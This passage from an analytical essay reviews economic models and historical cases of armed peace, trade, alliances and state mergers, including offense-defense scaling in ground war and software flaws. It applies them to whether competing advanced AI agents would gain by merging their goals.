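- **Very destructive wars.** Peace is stable even without trade. Trade can still make it cheaper, because the two countries may not need arms at all if their products are different enough and neither country is much richer than the other.
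- **Moderately destructive wars.** The gains from trade can be enough to keep the peace if the two products are very different. If they are similar, peace lasts only when one country is much richer than the other.

The last result holds because equals arm most heavily against each other, so each would save more by eliminating the other. A poor country can't afford many arms, and its rich neighbor doesn't need many, so neither would gain much by fighting to end the need for them. Bressler and colleagues consider only two sides with equal resources, so their example may overstate the cost of peace between agents of very different sizes if Garfinkel and Syropoulos are right.

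In Fearon's 2011 model, another danger arises when the two sides have different aims. If one state wants conquest and the other only wants safety, each may gamble on whether the other will arm, and the ambitious state attacks if it arms and the other does not. Fearon finds the risk of war fairly low in this case, but it still creates an expected loss that a merger would remove.

Trade therefore works best as a substitute for merging when each agent produces something that the other can't easily make and would lose in a war. Two AIs that could copy each other's methods might have little to trade except raw materials, which they would also be most likely to fight over, so trade would do less to protect the peace between them than it does between countries with different industries.

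### What military budgets can and cannot show

World military spending gives a rough idea of what armed peace costs today. It totaled $1,739 billion in 2017, or 2.2% of world output, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimate cited in *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2019). In 2022, Garfinkel and Syropoulos still put the share at just over 2%. They also note that it had fallen considerably since the end of the Cold War.

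If a world without rival states saved all of that money, it would have about 2% more to spend on everything else. This gain is smaller than most of those in the examples above, and it supports the view that merging saves little where deterrence is cheap.

However, a low arms budget doesn't show that defense is strong. In the worked example, each side would spend 2.2% of its income on arms if m = 0.19 and war cost 0.5, or if m = 0.74 and war cost 0.59. In the first case, the two sides are safe because attack is difficult. In the second, attack is much easier and peace depends almost entirely on the damage a war would do, so a weapon that made war less costly to the attacker would be much more dangerous.

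The 2.2% also leaves out the damage from wars that arms fail to prevent, including the dead, the ruined cities and the interrupted trade. It leaves out the risk of nuclear war too, which could easily be the largest loss. If there were a 0.1% chance each year of a war that permanently destroyed half of the world's output, the expected loss at an interest rate of 5% would be about 1% of output per year, nearly half of what the world spends on its armed forces. Nobody knows the true probability, but if it were ten times higher, the expected loss would be several times the military budget.

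In other respects, the budget overstates what a merger between two agents would save. States also use their armed forces to control their own territory, help allies and deter third parties. The model has no third parties, but if two of five equal rivals merged, the other three might arm more heavily in response.

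## Whether growing capability favors attack or defense

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that in many kinds of conflict, equal growth on both sides tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. The models of armed peace leave out this effect. They hold the offense parameter fixed while the two sides choose how much to arm, and in their formula, doubling both sides' forces leaves the attacker's chance of winning unchanged. Two agents that both grew a thousand times stronger would therefore be no safer and no more exposed than before.

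Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, F(A, D), where A and D are the attacker's and defender's investments. The function can give the attacker's chance of winning or a degree of success, such as the amount of territory taken. They measure the offense-defense balance in two ways. The first is the attacker's success when the two investments are in a fixed ratio, for instance when they are equal. The second is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment the attacker needs to reach a chosen level of success. Higher values on either measure mean that attack is easier, and both can change as the defender invests more.

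Older definitions of the offense-defense balance often hide how it changes as both sides spend more. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a rival that spends $1 million, one common definition puts the balance at 3:1, which implies that $6 million would just defeat $2 million. But a defender who can afford only half a wall gets little protection, because the attacker can go through the gap. With twice the money, the defender can close it. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany's 1940 invasion plan depended on that gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defense would have done notably better with twice the resources on both sides.

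### Soldiers on a front

In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of several points along a front. The defender can't tell where, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops at a few points, but only up to a limit, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery. Defenders also have a local advantage, which an old rule of thumb puts at three to one.

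Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the model with ten points and a two-to-one local advantage for the defender. At most one unit of force fits at each point. If each side has two units, the defender spreads its force evenly, with 0.2 units at each point, and the attacker sends one unit to each of two points. The defenders at each of those two points destroy 0.4 units before they are gone, so 0.6 units get through at each, or 1.2 in total.

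| Forces on each side | Defenders at each point | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 or more | 0.5 or more | 0 |

With five units, the defender can stop the densest possible attack at every point. Since only one unit fits at each point, even an attacker with fifty units would fail. In the formula used in the models of armed peace, by contrast, enough extra force always gives the attacker a good chance.

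The model treats all points as alike and leaves out reinforcements, but Garfinkel and Dafoe find that reasonable changes to these assumptions don't affect the basic mechanism. In 1991, Stephen Biddle and colleagues built a more detailed model, with several dozen parameters, that predicts the same rise and fall. The Normandy landings of 1944 also fit the pattern. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so the German army had to spread its troops thinly over many beaches. Congestion on Sword Beach suggests that the Allies were already near the limit of useful concentration. With far more troops on both sides, Germany could have held every beach it thought at risk.

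### Flaws in software

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model counts zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose that the defender's software contains 100 flaws and that each side finds each flaw with probability q, independently of the other. A flaw is open to attack if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, so the expected number of open flaws is

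100 × q × (1 − q)

| Share of flaws each side finds (q) | Expected number open to attack | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

When both sides are poor at finding flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use nearly every flaw it finds. As both improve, the defender misses fewer flaws, until none are left for the attacker to use.

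The other measure of the balance gives the same numbers. If the defender finds 50 of the 100 flaws, an attacker needs to find only 2 to expect one that is still open, so the defender must do 25 times as much work. If the defender finds 99, the attacker has to find all 100, and the two do about the same amount of work.

The expected number can mislead because an attacker often needs only one way in. The last column of the table, which goes beyond the paper, gives the chance that the attacker has at least one. When both sides find 99% of the flaws, that chance is still above 50%, and it doesn't fall to 1% until both sides find 99.99%. If a single flaw could be fatal to an agent, the dangerous period lasts much longer than the expected number suggests.

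### The assumptions behind the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated. That assumption favors the attacker, so relaxing it strengthens their conclusion. Two agents with the same search tools might find the same flaws in the same order, in which case few would stay open at any level of skill. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders and attackers seldom find the same flaws, so defensive searches do little good. His conclusion holds in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when discovery is poor. If the attacker finds only 1% of flaws, a defender that fixes ten removes, on average, a tenth of a flaw that the attacker would have found.

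The model also assumes a finite stock of flaws and no new code. Suppose better tools raise each side's discovery rate from 90% to 99%, but also let the defender write ten times as much software, with 1,000 flaws instead of 100. The expected number of open flaws then rises from 9 to 9.9, so the defender is no better off. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a similar prediction by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to bring more products to defend, and more complex ones, although it may also help people design software with fewer flaws. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm deciding how much AI to deploy. The firm can keep up by expanding its defenses in step if the number of ways into its systems grows in proportion to deployment, but even the best level of defense falls behind if that number grows faster.

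A third, implicit assumption is that the defender fixes every flaw it finds before anyone can use it. If it fixes only 80% of them in time, the expected number of open flaws is 100 × q × (1 − 0.8q). This is 30 when each side finds half the flaws and still about 21 when each finds 99%. A week's delay in installing a patch also becomes more dangerous as attackers speed up, since it matters little if they need months to exploit a flaw but a great deal if they need an hour. Fixes can also introduce flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes attackers who hide new flaws in the patches they offer to overworked maintainers. According to research it cites, such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and automated checks detect only about 62% of these attacks.

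More generally, Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together produce the pattern. A defender that fully covers a point must be able to hold it. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment, but the attacker must be able to find gaps at some lower level of investment. Finally, the attack as a whole must succeed to some degree if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at every point.

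Missile defense probably fails the condition about covering every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target and the ship fires two at each missile, 4% of the missiles get through, which averages 0.4 out of 10 but 40 out of 1,000. A solid wall of interceptors would protect the ship, but they would interfere with one another long before they were that dense. The same arithmetic applies to cities, where a single nuclear warhead is a catastrophe. Drones, however, can hover, coordinate closely and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough defensive swarm might fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

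If missiles always favor attack, that doesn't necessarily make merging more valuable, because growing arsenals can also bring about the ruinous war condition.

### Whether there is one balance to measure

In these cases, the answer depends on the weapon, which raises the question of what "the" balance refers to. In *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), the political scientist Jack Levy judged the concept too vague to be useful for theoretical analysis. Writers had used it to mean the ease of conquest, the nature of weapons, the resources an attacker needs and the advantage of striking first, so a claim could be true in one sense and false in another. He thought those factors should be studied separately.

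Garfinkel and Dafoe accept part of this. They prefer to speak of "an" offense–defense balance for a particular goal, form of conflict and set of actors. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that a single AI system can favor attack in one field and defense in another. Even two agents with the same kind of weapon may have two balances between them, one for each direction of attack. If A keeps all its computers on one site and B spreads them over a thousand, A is much easier to attack than B, so no single value of m describes the pair. The models of armed peace assume a single value, so they are most reliable for agents that are built and situated similarly.

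Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that the balance, however defined, does not move much. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable increase in biological attacks. Per capita deaths in war varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but show almost no long-run trend. He tentatively suggests that this is because attackers have to defend themselves too. A country must hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security, so a technology that favors either attack or defense may not shift power much.

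Critics deny that war deaths measure the balance between attack and defense. Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, notes that the standard theory predicts more wars when attack is easy and longer wars when defense is strong, so either could raise the death rate. In the comments on Tabarrok's post, Ben Stewart lists technologies that clearly did change how well attack worked, such as the cannons that made castles obsolete. Another commenter, gwern, points out that a record of deaths can't include deaths from weapons nobody has used. Very few governments have ever been able to build, say, a nuclear weapon designed to poison a whole continent, so their restraint so far is weak evidence about the future.

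The critics have the stronger argument about measurement, but Tabarrok's follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, makes a point that holds even if they are right. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than its carriers are worth. The more value a new weapon threatens, the more the defender can afford to spend against it, so the outcome changes less than the technology does.

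This is a good reason to expect stable outcomes, but stability can be expensive. If the cheapest countermeasure cost $1 billion, the carriers would survive, but the navy would have spent $1 billion to protect them. Two agents could avoid that kind of spending by merging. A flat record of war deaths is therefore compatible with either a small or a large gain from merging.

Critics also argue that strategy and politics matter more than technology. The same fortifications can stop an invasion or prove useless, depending on where the attacker goes. Even a missile shield, which seems purely defensive, may encourage its owner to attack by removing the fear of retaliation. Alliances can protect a state that could not defend itself alone. Beliefs matter too. Before 1914, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened defense. Fearon's draft *The Offense-Defense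 Balance and War Since 1648* suggests that military technology has historically affected war in the opposite way from what is conventionally believed.

The part of this critique about mistakes may apply less to advanced agents, since agents that reason well should misjudge weapons less often than the generals of 1914 did. But alliances would matter as much to these agents as to states. Instead of improving their own defenses or merging, two agents might do better to find a third that will defend whichever of them is attacked.

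### What recent work on AI adds

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguish between introducing new kinds of weapon and adding more of an existing kind. The effects of a new kind are hard to predict because both sides discover the right tactics by trial and error. The effects of adding more are easier to analyze, and AI could lead to more drones and to the discovery of more software flaws. They cite security expert Bruce Schneier's suggestion that AI may eventually make it possible to find and fix every flaw in a given program, but warn that attackers could benefit most before then.

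By 2026, researchers had not settled whether more capable AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the balance in computer security as uncertain and changeable, depending partly on choices about who gets access to AI models and who pays for research. Attackers can tolerate failures, but defenders of critical services need reliable tools and have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* considers organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, which could face attackers with the latest AI while their own defenses stay the same. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant advantage for attackers in contests between AI agents, even when a defense counted only if it kept the service running.

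On this evidence, much of the attackers' present advantage comes from institutions being slow to fix software flaws. Advanced agents that maintain their own software might fix flaws within minutes. They would then fit Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumptions better than any hospital or government office does today.

But a defender that relies on AI also gives the attacker a new target. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares how much one more unit of AI helps the attacker with how much it helps the defender. Before either side has invested, the ratio of the two depends only on how well AI works for each side. Once the defender has deployed AI, the attacker gains an extra return from disabling or deceiving it. Investment therefore changes the ratio here too, but in the attacker's favor, which delays the defender's advantage.

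### A truce instead of a merger

If growing capability eventually favors defense, the costly middle stage, where merging gains the most, is temporary. In the worked example from the models of armed peace, merging saved two agents a combined 0.40 per period when m was 0.6, but only 0.02 when m was 0.1. Suppose their growing capability moves m from 0.6 to 0.1 after 20 periods.

| Interest rate | Value today of the savings if the costly stretch never ends | If it ends after 20 periods | Expected cost of a 2% risk that the successor is worthless |
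|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 28 | 44 |

The less patient agents should merge in both cases. The very patient ones should merge if the costly stretch never ends, but not if it lasts only 20 periods, because they would be accepting a permanent risk that the successor's goals drift to avoid 20 periods of expense. A truce that let them disarm for those 20 periods would save them about 8 without that risk.

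This assumes that the passage happens only once. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, technology can also create new forms of conflict, such as cyberattacks, and each new form may start at the low levels of investment where growth helps the attacker. Agents that keep inventing weapons could spend most of their time in such passages, which would restore the case for a permanent merger.

Under a truce of this kind, the temptation to cheat fades as the end approaches because attacks stop working. This is an advantage over most agreements with an end date, where each side is usually tempted to cheat just before the end, when the other can no longer punish it by withdrawing cooperation. The danger in this truce comes earlier, and it is greatest if one agent is ahead. Suppose each agent's software starts with 100 flaws, and A finds 90% of the flaws in any software while B finds 50%. After each has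 fixed the flaws it found in its own software, A can expect to find 45 open flaws in B's, while B can expect to find only 5 in A's. They could reduce the danger by agreeing to report every flaw they find in each other's software, so that the other could fix it, but neither could easily prove that it had reported them all.

The agent that is ahead also knows that its advantage will not last. O'Keefe observes that a temporary period of easy attack can be enough for permanent conquest, and that an agent has reason to strike quickly because the period is short. In the worked example, a war costs the two agents 1.0 per period from then on, a present value of 1,000 at an interest rate of 0.1%. The truce is therefore better than the merger for the very patient agents only if the chance that it ends in war over all 20 periods is below about 2.4%.

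## Military technology and the size and number of states

States have merged, conquered one another and broken apart for thousands of years, so their history is the longest record for testing the thesis. If merging is beneficial mainly because it prevents conflict, states should grow when danger rises and split when it falls.

The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain the size of states as a trade-off. A large state spreads the cost of courts, roads and armies over more taxpayers, but it also contains more people who disagree about how to run it, and they all have to live with one foreign policy and legal system. Economists call the loss from this compromise a heterogeneity cost. Merging agents face a similar loss when their successor has to serve two sets of goals.

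### Why danger makes states larger

In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000; revised version published 2006), Alesina and Spolaore model the world as a line with people spread evenly along it. A person's place on the line represents both where they live and what sort of government they want. Each country puts its government at its midpoint, because a majority would vote down any other location. Citizens lose g for each unit of distance between them and their government, and every government costs K regardless of the country's population.

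People meet at random. When two people from different countries meet, with probability p force determines how they divide something worth 2e. In that case, each gets a share in proportion to what their country spends on arms.

Now suppose that a world of N countries considers adding one more. The median voter would gain a closer government. But taxpayers would have to fund the extra government, and each would also pay more for defense, because people in smaller countries meet more foreigners. The gain and the cost balance when the number of countries is close to

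N = √[(g − p × e) / 2K]

Danger therefore offsets part of people's dislike of a distant government. For example, let g and e both be 10 and K be 0.25.

| Chance that force decides a dispute between foreigners (p) | Number of countries | Share of all meetings that end in conflict | Defense spending per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 55% | 3 | 37% | 1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 15% | 0.75 |

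When the danger is greatest, everyone lives in one country and nobody needs an army. When the danger falls to 80%, that country splits, and conflict and arms appear. Both decline only when the danger falls further. Alesina and Spolaore use this effect to explain why local wars did not become rarer after the Cold War and why military budgets were slow to fall. The number of wars is therefore a poor guide to the value of union, since conflict can increase because people feel safe enough to separate.

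In *War, Peace, and the Size of Countries*, Alesina and Spolaore (2005) model states that can settle disputes by bargaining or by war. They find that clearer property rights between countries may lead to breakups and more local conflicts. This fits Coase's argument, discussed earlier, that parties gain less from merging when something else protects their property.

Alesina and Spolaore list several gaps in their 2000 model. It leaves out alliances and assumes that every pair of foreigners is equally likely to come into conflict. It also assumes that people choose their borders by vote, which few people could do for most of history. The model doesn't directly include the offense–defense balance either. Neither side in a dispute gains an advantage by attacking, so the danger in the table is the chance that force will matter.

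### How much an alliance can save

Spolaore (2009), in *National Borders, Conflict and Peace*, adds alliances. There are three equal populations, A, B and C, and each pair disputes a territory worth 1. The pair divides the territory in proportion to their arms, and each population uses the same arms in both of its disputes. A and B can stay independent, sign a pact not to attack each other, form an alliance that also combines their arms against C, or form a union with a single army.

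| Arrangement between A and B | Arms of A and B together | Arms of C | Left for A and for B, each | Left for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Non-aggression pact | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Alliance | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Union | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A union gives A and B 0.25 more each than independence, and an alliance gives them eight-ninths of that gain. Allies spend too little on arms because each ignores the protection it provides to the other. A union corrects this and wins more territory from C, but the cost of the larger army offsets most of the benefit. A and B therefore prefer union to independence if its heterogeneity cost is below 0.25 each, but they prefer it to an alliance only if that cost is below 1/36, or about 0.03.

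If the two populations spend resources competing for control of their common government, the cost of their differences rises by half. The limits then fall to 1/6 and 1/54.

When C's neighbors move from an alliance to a union, C's consumption falls from 0.89 to 0.50, and the total for all three falls from 2.33 to 2.00, because the three together spend more on arms. A merger can therefore benefit the agents that merge and still leave the world worse off. Earlier sections measured the gain for two agents alone, where this can't happen.

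The model favors alliances in one respect, by assuming that A and B can bind themselves not to attack each other. If they can't, the choice is between union and independence, and the gain from union is nine times as large.

### Open trade as a substitute for size

A large country also gives its companies a large home market. In *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration*, Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000) argue that this benefit depends on barriers to trade. If goods cross borders freely, companies in a small country can sell to the whole world, so the country loses little by being small.

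Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, tested whether a larger population adds less to growth in countries that are more open to trade, using data on up to 113 countries between 1960 and 1999. They measured openness as imports plus exports as a share of national output. They estimate that ten times the population would have raised annual growth by 0.78 percentage points in Argentina, where that share averaged 15%, and by 0.33 points in South Korea, where it averaged 54%. The estimated effect falls to zero at a share of about 82%.

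Openness likewise matters most to small countries. A 42 percentage point increase in openness would have added 1.4 points to annual growth in the Seychelles, the smallest country in the sample. It would have added 0.4 points in Mali, which had the median population, and nothing in a country the size of France.

These estimates may not isolate the effect of trade. Growth may also increase trade, and governments that restrict trade often have other harmful policies. Alesina and colleagues tried to address this by using geographical features, such as whether a country is an island or has a coast. The pattern remained, although some estimates were no longer statistically significant.

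The evidence is still relevant to one gain from merging that is unrelated to war, which is access to a larger market. A trade agreement can also provide that access, so cheap trade reduces the gain from merging even between agents that pose no threat to each other.

### Conquest in China and Japan

Bressler and colleagues offer China and Japan as cases in which a long and damaging rivalry ended because attacking became easier. Several Chinese kingdoms fought for supremacy between 475 and 221 BC. Early in this period, attackers could rarely take a walled city. Later, battering rams, catapults and rolling towers made even the strongest walls vulnerable, and permanent professional armies replaced feudal forces that were more likely to desert. Between 230 and 221 BC, the kingdom of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another.

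This sequence fits Van Evera's observation that when attack is easy, each conquest helps the attacker make the next. Each kingdom Qin took gave it more grain and soldiers for the next campaign. Its rivals had formed alliances against it several times, but these fell apart, so in practice the rivals could not rely on the kind of alliance that does so well in Spolaore's model.

The first Qin emperor declared in an inscription that people would never need to take up arms again. His dynasty collapsed in rebellion about 15 years after it unified China. The Han dynasty soon reunited the country, but after it fell in AD 220, China was divided for most of the next 370 years, even though people still knew how to build catapults. Siege technology helps explain how one kingdom could conquer the rest, but it doesn't explain why China held together in some centuries and not in others.

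In late fifteenth-century Japan, power passed to hundreds of independent warlords. Their armies were temporary collections of small bands, rarely with more than a few dozen warriors each, so a warlord could seldom hold much new land. In the late sixteenth century, Oda Nobunaga, Toyotomi Hideyoshi and Tokugawa Ieyasu built large permanent armies. Hideyoshi also used siege cannon and blockades to take castles quickly, often with few casualties, and he had united the country by 1590. Ieyasu took control after winning a decisive battle in 1600, and his successors ruled a largely peaceful Japan until 1868.

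In the models of armed peace, a victor can stop paying for arms at once, but Hideyoshi could not. He had an idle army of about 250,000 men, and he had won over many warlords by promising them riches from future conquests. In 1592 he invaded Korea, starting a war that lasted six years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Maintaining peace also took continuing effort under the Tokugawa regime, which made lords keep their families in the capital as hostages.

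A merged AI might avoid both problems. It could dismantle weapons without finding work for soldiers, and it would have no defeated lords to watch. But an AI that conquered its rivals with the help of allies might owe them as much as Hideyoshi owed his.

### Cannon, fortresses and money in Europe

In Europe, the advantage also shifted toward attack in the fifteenth century, when heavy cannon began to break down high stone walls. Ottoman guns helped take Constantinople in 1453. Italian engineers then developed the bastioned fortress, which had low, thick walls and projecting angles from which defenders could fire along every side. By the mid-sixteenth century, the siege of such a fortress could again last many months.

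Consolidation in Europe continued after that point. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units there in 1500 and only about 25 in 1900. This suggests that easy attack was not the main cause of consolidation, because the process should otherwise have stalled.

In a 2015 study of state capacity and military conflict, Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth trace the change to the cost of war. Fortresses, guns and bigger armies made money more important to victory. Cohesive states responded by building better tax systems, while divided states dropped out of the competition. Data from 374 battles are consistent with this account.

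If they are right, a technology can strengthen defense and still eliminate small states, because only large ones can afford it. That complicates the thesis, which links strong defense with small gains from merging. A bastioned fortress made a town harder to take, but a prince who couldn't pay for one was no safer. Similarly, if two AIs each needed an expensive defensive system, and one system could protect both equally well, they could halve their total cost by sharing it through a merger or an alliance.

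Scott Abramson challenged the military explanation in 2017. Using data on European states between 1100 and 1790, he found that small states continued to thrive long after the new weapons arrived. He attributes much of the variation to economic development, because rich towns could stay independent. Much of the decline in Tilly's count also came some three centuries after siege cannon, so cannon can hardly explain it. The Napoleonic Wars and the settlement that followed reduced roughly 300 German territories to 39, and most of those joined the German Empire in 1871.

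Geography also helps determine whether an invasion succeeds. According to Bressler and colleagues, Napoleon invaded Prussia in 1806 with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Six years later, he invaded Russia with an army more than four times as large and lost most of it. Weapons had changed little, but Russia had longer distances, worse roads and less food for an army to seize.

Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues (2023) simulated the growth of states across Eurasia. Differences in terrain were enough to produce a united China and a divided Europe in their simulations. So were differences in farmland, because northern China has a large, fertile core from which a state could expand. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) emphasized outside threats instead. China faced a severe threat from one direction, the northern steppe, which favored a single powerful state. Europe faced smaller threats from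 several directions and remained fragmented.

Terrain changes too slowly to explain why states united when they did, but it can explain why similar weapons led to union in one region and not in another. This is a reason to examine two agents' circumstances before drawing conclusions from the technology they share.

### Unions by agreement

Conquest shows what consolidation can save, but not whether rivals could have agreed to it. Unions that both sides accepted are the closest historical match to a merger, and they are rare.

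England and Scotland shared a monarch from 1603 and combined their parliaments in 1707. England was at war with France and feared that Scotland might choose a different monarch, who could ally with France. Scotland had lost much of its capital in a failed attempt to found a colony in Panama, and English law shut Scottish merchants out of trade with England's colonies. In 1705 the English parliament passed an act that threatened to block Scotland's main exports unless Scotland opened negotiations.

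Threat, trade and coercion therefore all contributed to the union. Its terms resembled those of a negotiated merger. Scotland received 45 of the 558 seats in the new House of Commons and a payment of almost £400,000, and it kept its own courts and church. Keeping these institutions separate reduced the heterogeneity cost by leaving some sensitive matters out of the common government, but it also made the 1707 union a partial merger. Supporters of the old royal line still led major uprisings in 1715 and 1745.

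The American states were already allied when delegates drafted the Constitution in 1787. Congress could ask the states for money but could not make them pay, so each had a reason to leave the burden to the others, much as the allies do in Spolaore's model. In *Federalist* 3 to 8, essays supporting the Constitution, John Jay and Alexander Hamilton argued that separate American countries would fight each other and need standing armies, and that fear of war would lead their citizens to give up liberties. Supporters of the Constitution also wanted a common market.

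Most states joined without coercion, although Rhode Island ratified the Constitution only in 1790, after the Senate had voted to cut off its trade. The essays are advocacy, so they are better evidence of how supporters justified the union than of what would have happened without it. The union also failed to prevent the Civil War of 1861 to 1865, in which more than 600,000 soldiers died. Its members had kept incompatible aims, above all over slavery.

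Bressler and colleagues suggest that preserving the union was worth the Civil War even apart from the immorality of slavery, since separate countries would still have faced the burdens of rivalry. This assumes that a divided America would have stayed heavily armed. The United States and Canada share a long land border and are very unequal in power, yet for most of their history they have spent almost nothing on defense against each other. Their peace is a strong counterexample to the view that neighbors must unite to avoid an arms race.

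The European Defence Community was a serious plan for union that failed. In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create a common European army. The French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954. By then Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended in an armistice. Many French politicians also disliked giving up control of their army almost as much as they disliked German rearmament. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 instead.

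Spolaore's comparison fits this case well. The Soviet threat may have been large enough to make a common army better than each country defending itself alone. But NATO already offered protection backed by the United States, so a common army was worthwhile only if its small advantage over an alliance outweighed its political drawbacks.

The European Union later combined its members' markets without taking over their armies. Alesina and colleagues note that it therefore lacks a monopoly on the use of force, the usual mark of a state. They add that separatists in regions such as Scotland and Catalonia have cited the common market to argue that independence would be affordable.

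### Why the number of states rose after 1945

Alesina and colleagues count 74 independent countries in 1948, 89 in 1950 and 193 in 2001. Many of the new ones were small. By 1995, 87 countries had fewer than 5 million people and 35 had fewer than 500,000.

Their preferred explanation is trade. Between the world wars, trade collapsed and borders hardly changed, even though many nationalist movements wanted their own states. After 1945, trade recovered and the number of countries grew. From 1870 onward, trade and the number of countries are strongly correlated even after their long-term trends are removed. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, a later summary of their work, Alesina and Spolaore name democratization alongside openness to trade. Alesina and Spolaore (1997) had already argued that it is easier for dictators than for democracies to ignore citizens who want to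 secede.

The effects of danger and trade are hard to separate because the two changed together. The years between the world wars combined high tariffs with dictatorships and expectations of war, while the decades after the Second World War brought freer trade and no war between the great powers. Spolaore describes an earlier model of his in which each condition supports the others. Large, closed blocs have more reason to fight, and the threat of fighting gives them a reason to stay large. Small, open countries can remain peaceful because they have less reason to fight and less need to be large. The same technology could support either outcome, so the number of states alone isn't enough to infer the offense–defense balance.

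Nuclear deterrence may have made large size less important to security, but it can't fully explain the increase in the number of states. Most new states had no nuclear weapons, and many had no ally that had promised to use them in their defense. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Less fear of invasion may have made the breakup more acceptable, as the theory predicts, but the breakup also helped reduce that fear.

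Decolonization accounts for a large part of the increase, but it is weak evidence about mergers because most inhabitants of the colonies had never accepted colonial rule. The colonial powers had gained territory and markets without having to compromise with the people they ruled. As Alesina and colleagues observe, denying those people citizenship avoided the political problems of a diverse population. Decolonization is therefore better evidence of the rising cost of holding conquered land than of the value of a voluntary union.

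A norm against conquest may also have helped weak states survive. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against another state's territory, and since then states have rarely absorbed others by force. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a large coalition drove it out the following year. This collective defense resembles the arrangement among AIs described earlier, in which a majority commits to helping the victim of any attack. Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that the norm is far from reliable, but it can make a small state safer even if military technology stays the same.

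All of these explanations are compatible with the idea that union is worth less in a safer and more open world. They differ on what made the world safer. Spolaore wrote in 2009 that systematic tests of the link between conflict and borders had yet to be developed.

### Easy attack inside, strong defense outside

Bressler and colleagues conclude that union should help most in a region where the parts can easily attack each other but outsiders cannot easily attack the whole. Their examples include the island of Great Britain, Japan's main island of Honshu, China (bounded by seas, deserts and mountains) and Italy (protected by the Alps).

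An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose A and B each need arms worth 8 to deter the other and arms worth 2 to deter outsiders, and the same arms serve both purposes. While separate, each spends 8. If they merge, each half needs only 2, which saves 12 in total. But if outsiders are so dangerous that each half needs 8 anyway, ending their rivalry saves nothing.

This result concerns a different saving from Alesina and Spolaore's finding that danger makes states larger, which it seems to contradict. An outside enemy gives A and B a reason to share the cost of defense, and an alliance often lets them do that nearly as well as a union would. If the danger is between A and B, the saving comes from ending their rivalry, which an alliance can't do if neither trusts the other to keep its word.

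Hamilton made a similar case in *Federalist* 8. The American states had few fortresses, so he expected the populous ones to overrun their neighbors easily if the union broke up. Because Europe was an ocean away, he compared a united America to Britain, which could manage without a large army at home because it was an island.

The claim is about where union would be beneficial, and it does not reliably predict where union will happen. Italy is bounded by the Alps and the sea, but it remained divided from the sixth century until the nineteenth. The Iberian peninsula is enclosed by the sea and the Pyrenees, but Spain and Portugal are still separate countries. Either attack within these regions was harder than it looks on a map, or the rivals could not agree on terms.

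Bressler and colleagues stop short of recommending a world state, because attacking across oceans and mountain ranges is hard. By the same reasoning, advanced agents would merge within regions where they could easily harm each other and remain separate across barriers that favor defense.

### What carries over to agents that can merge their goals

The savings from sharing a defense and ending a rivalry don't depend on human psychology, so they should apply to any agents that have to arm. Among such agents, too, an alliance might provide most of the gain from merging, and a merger could harm a third party.

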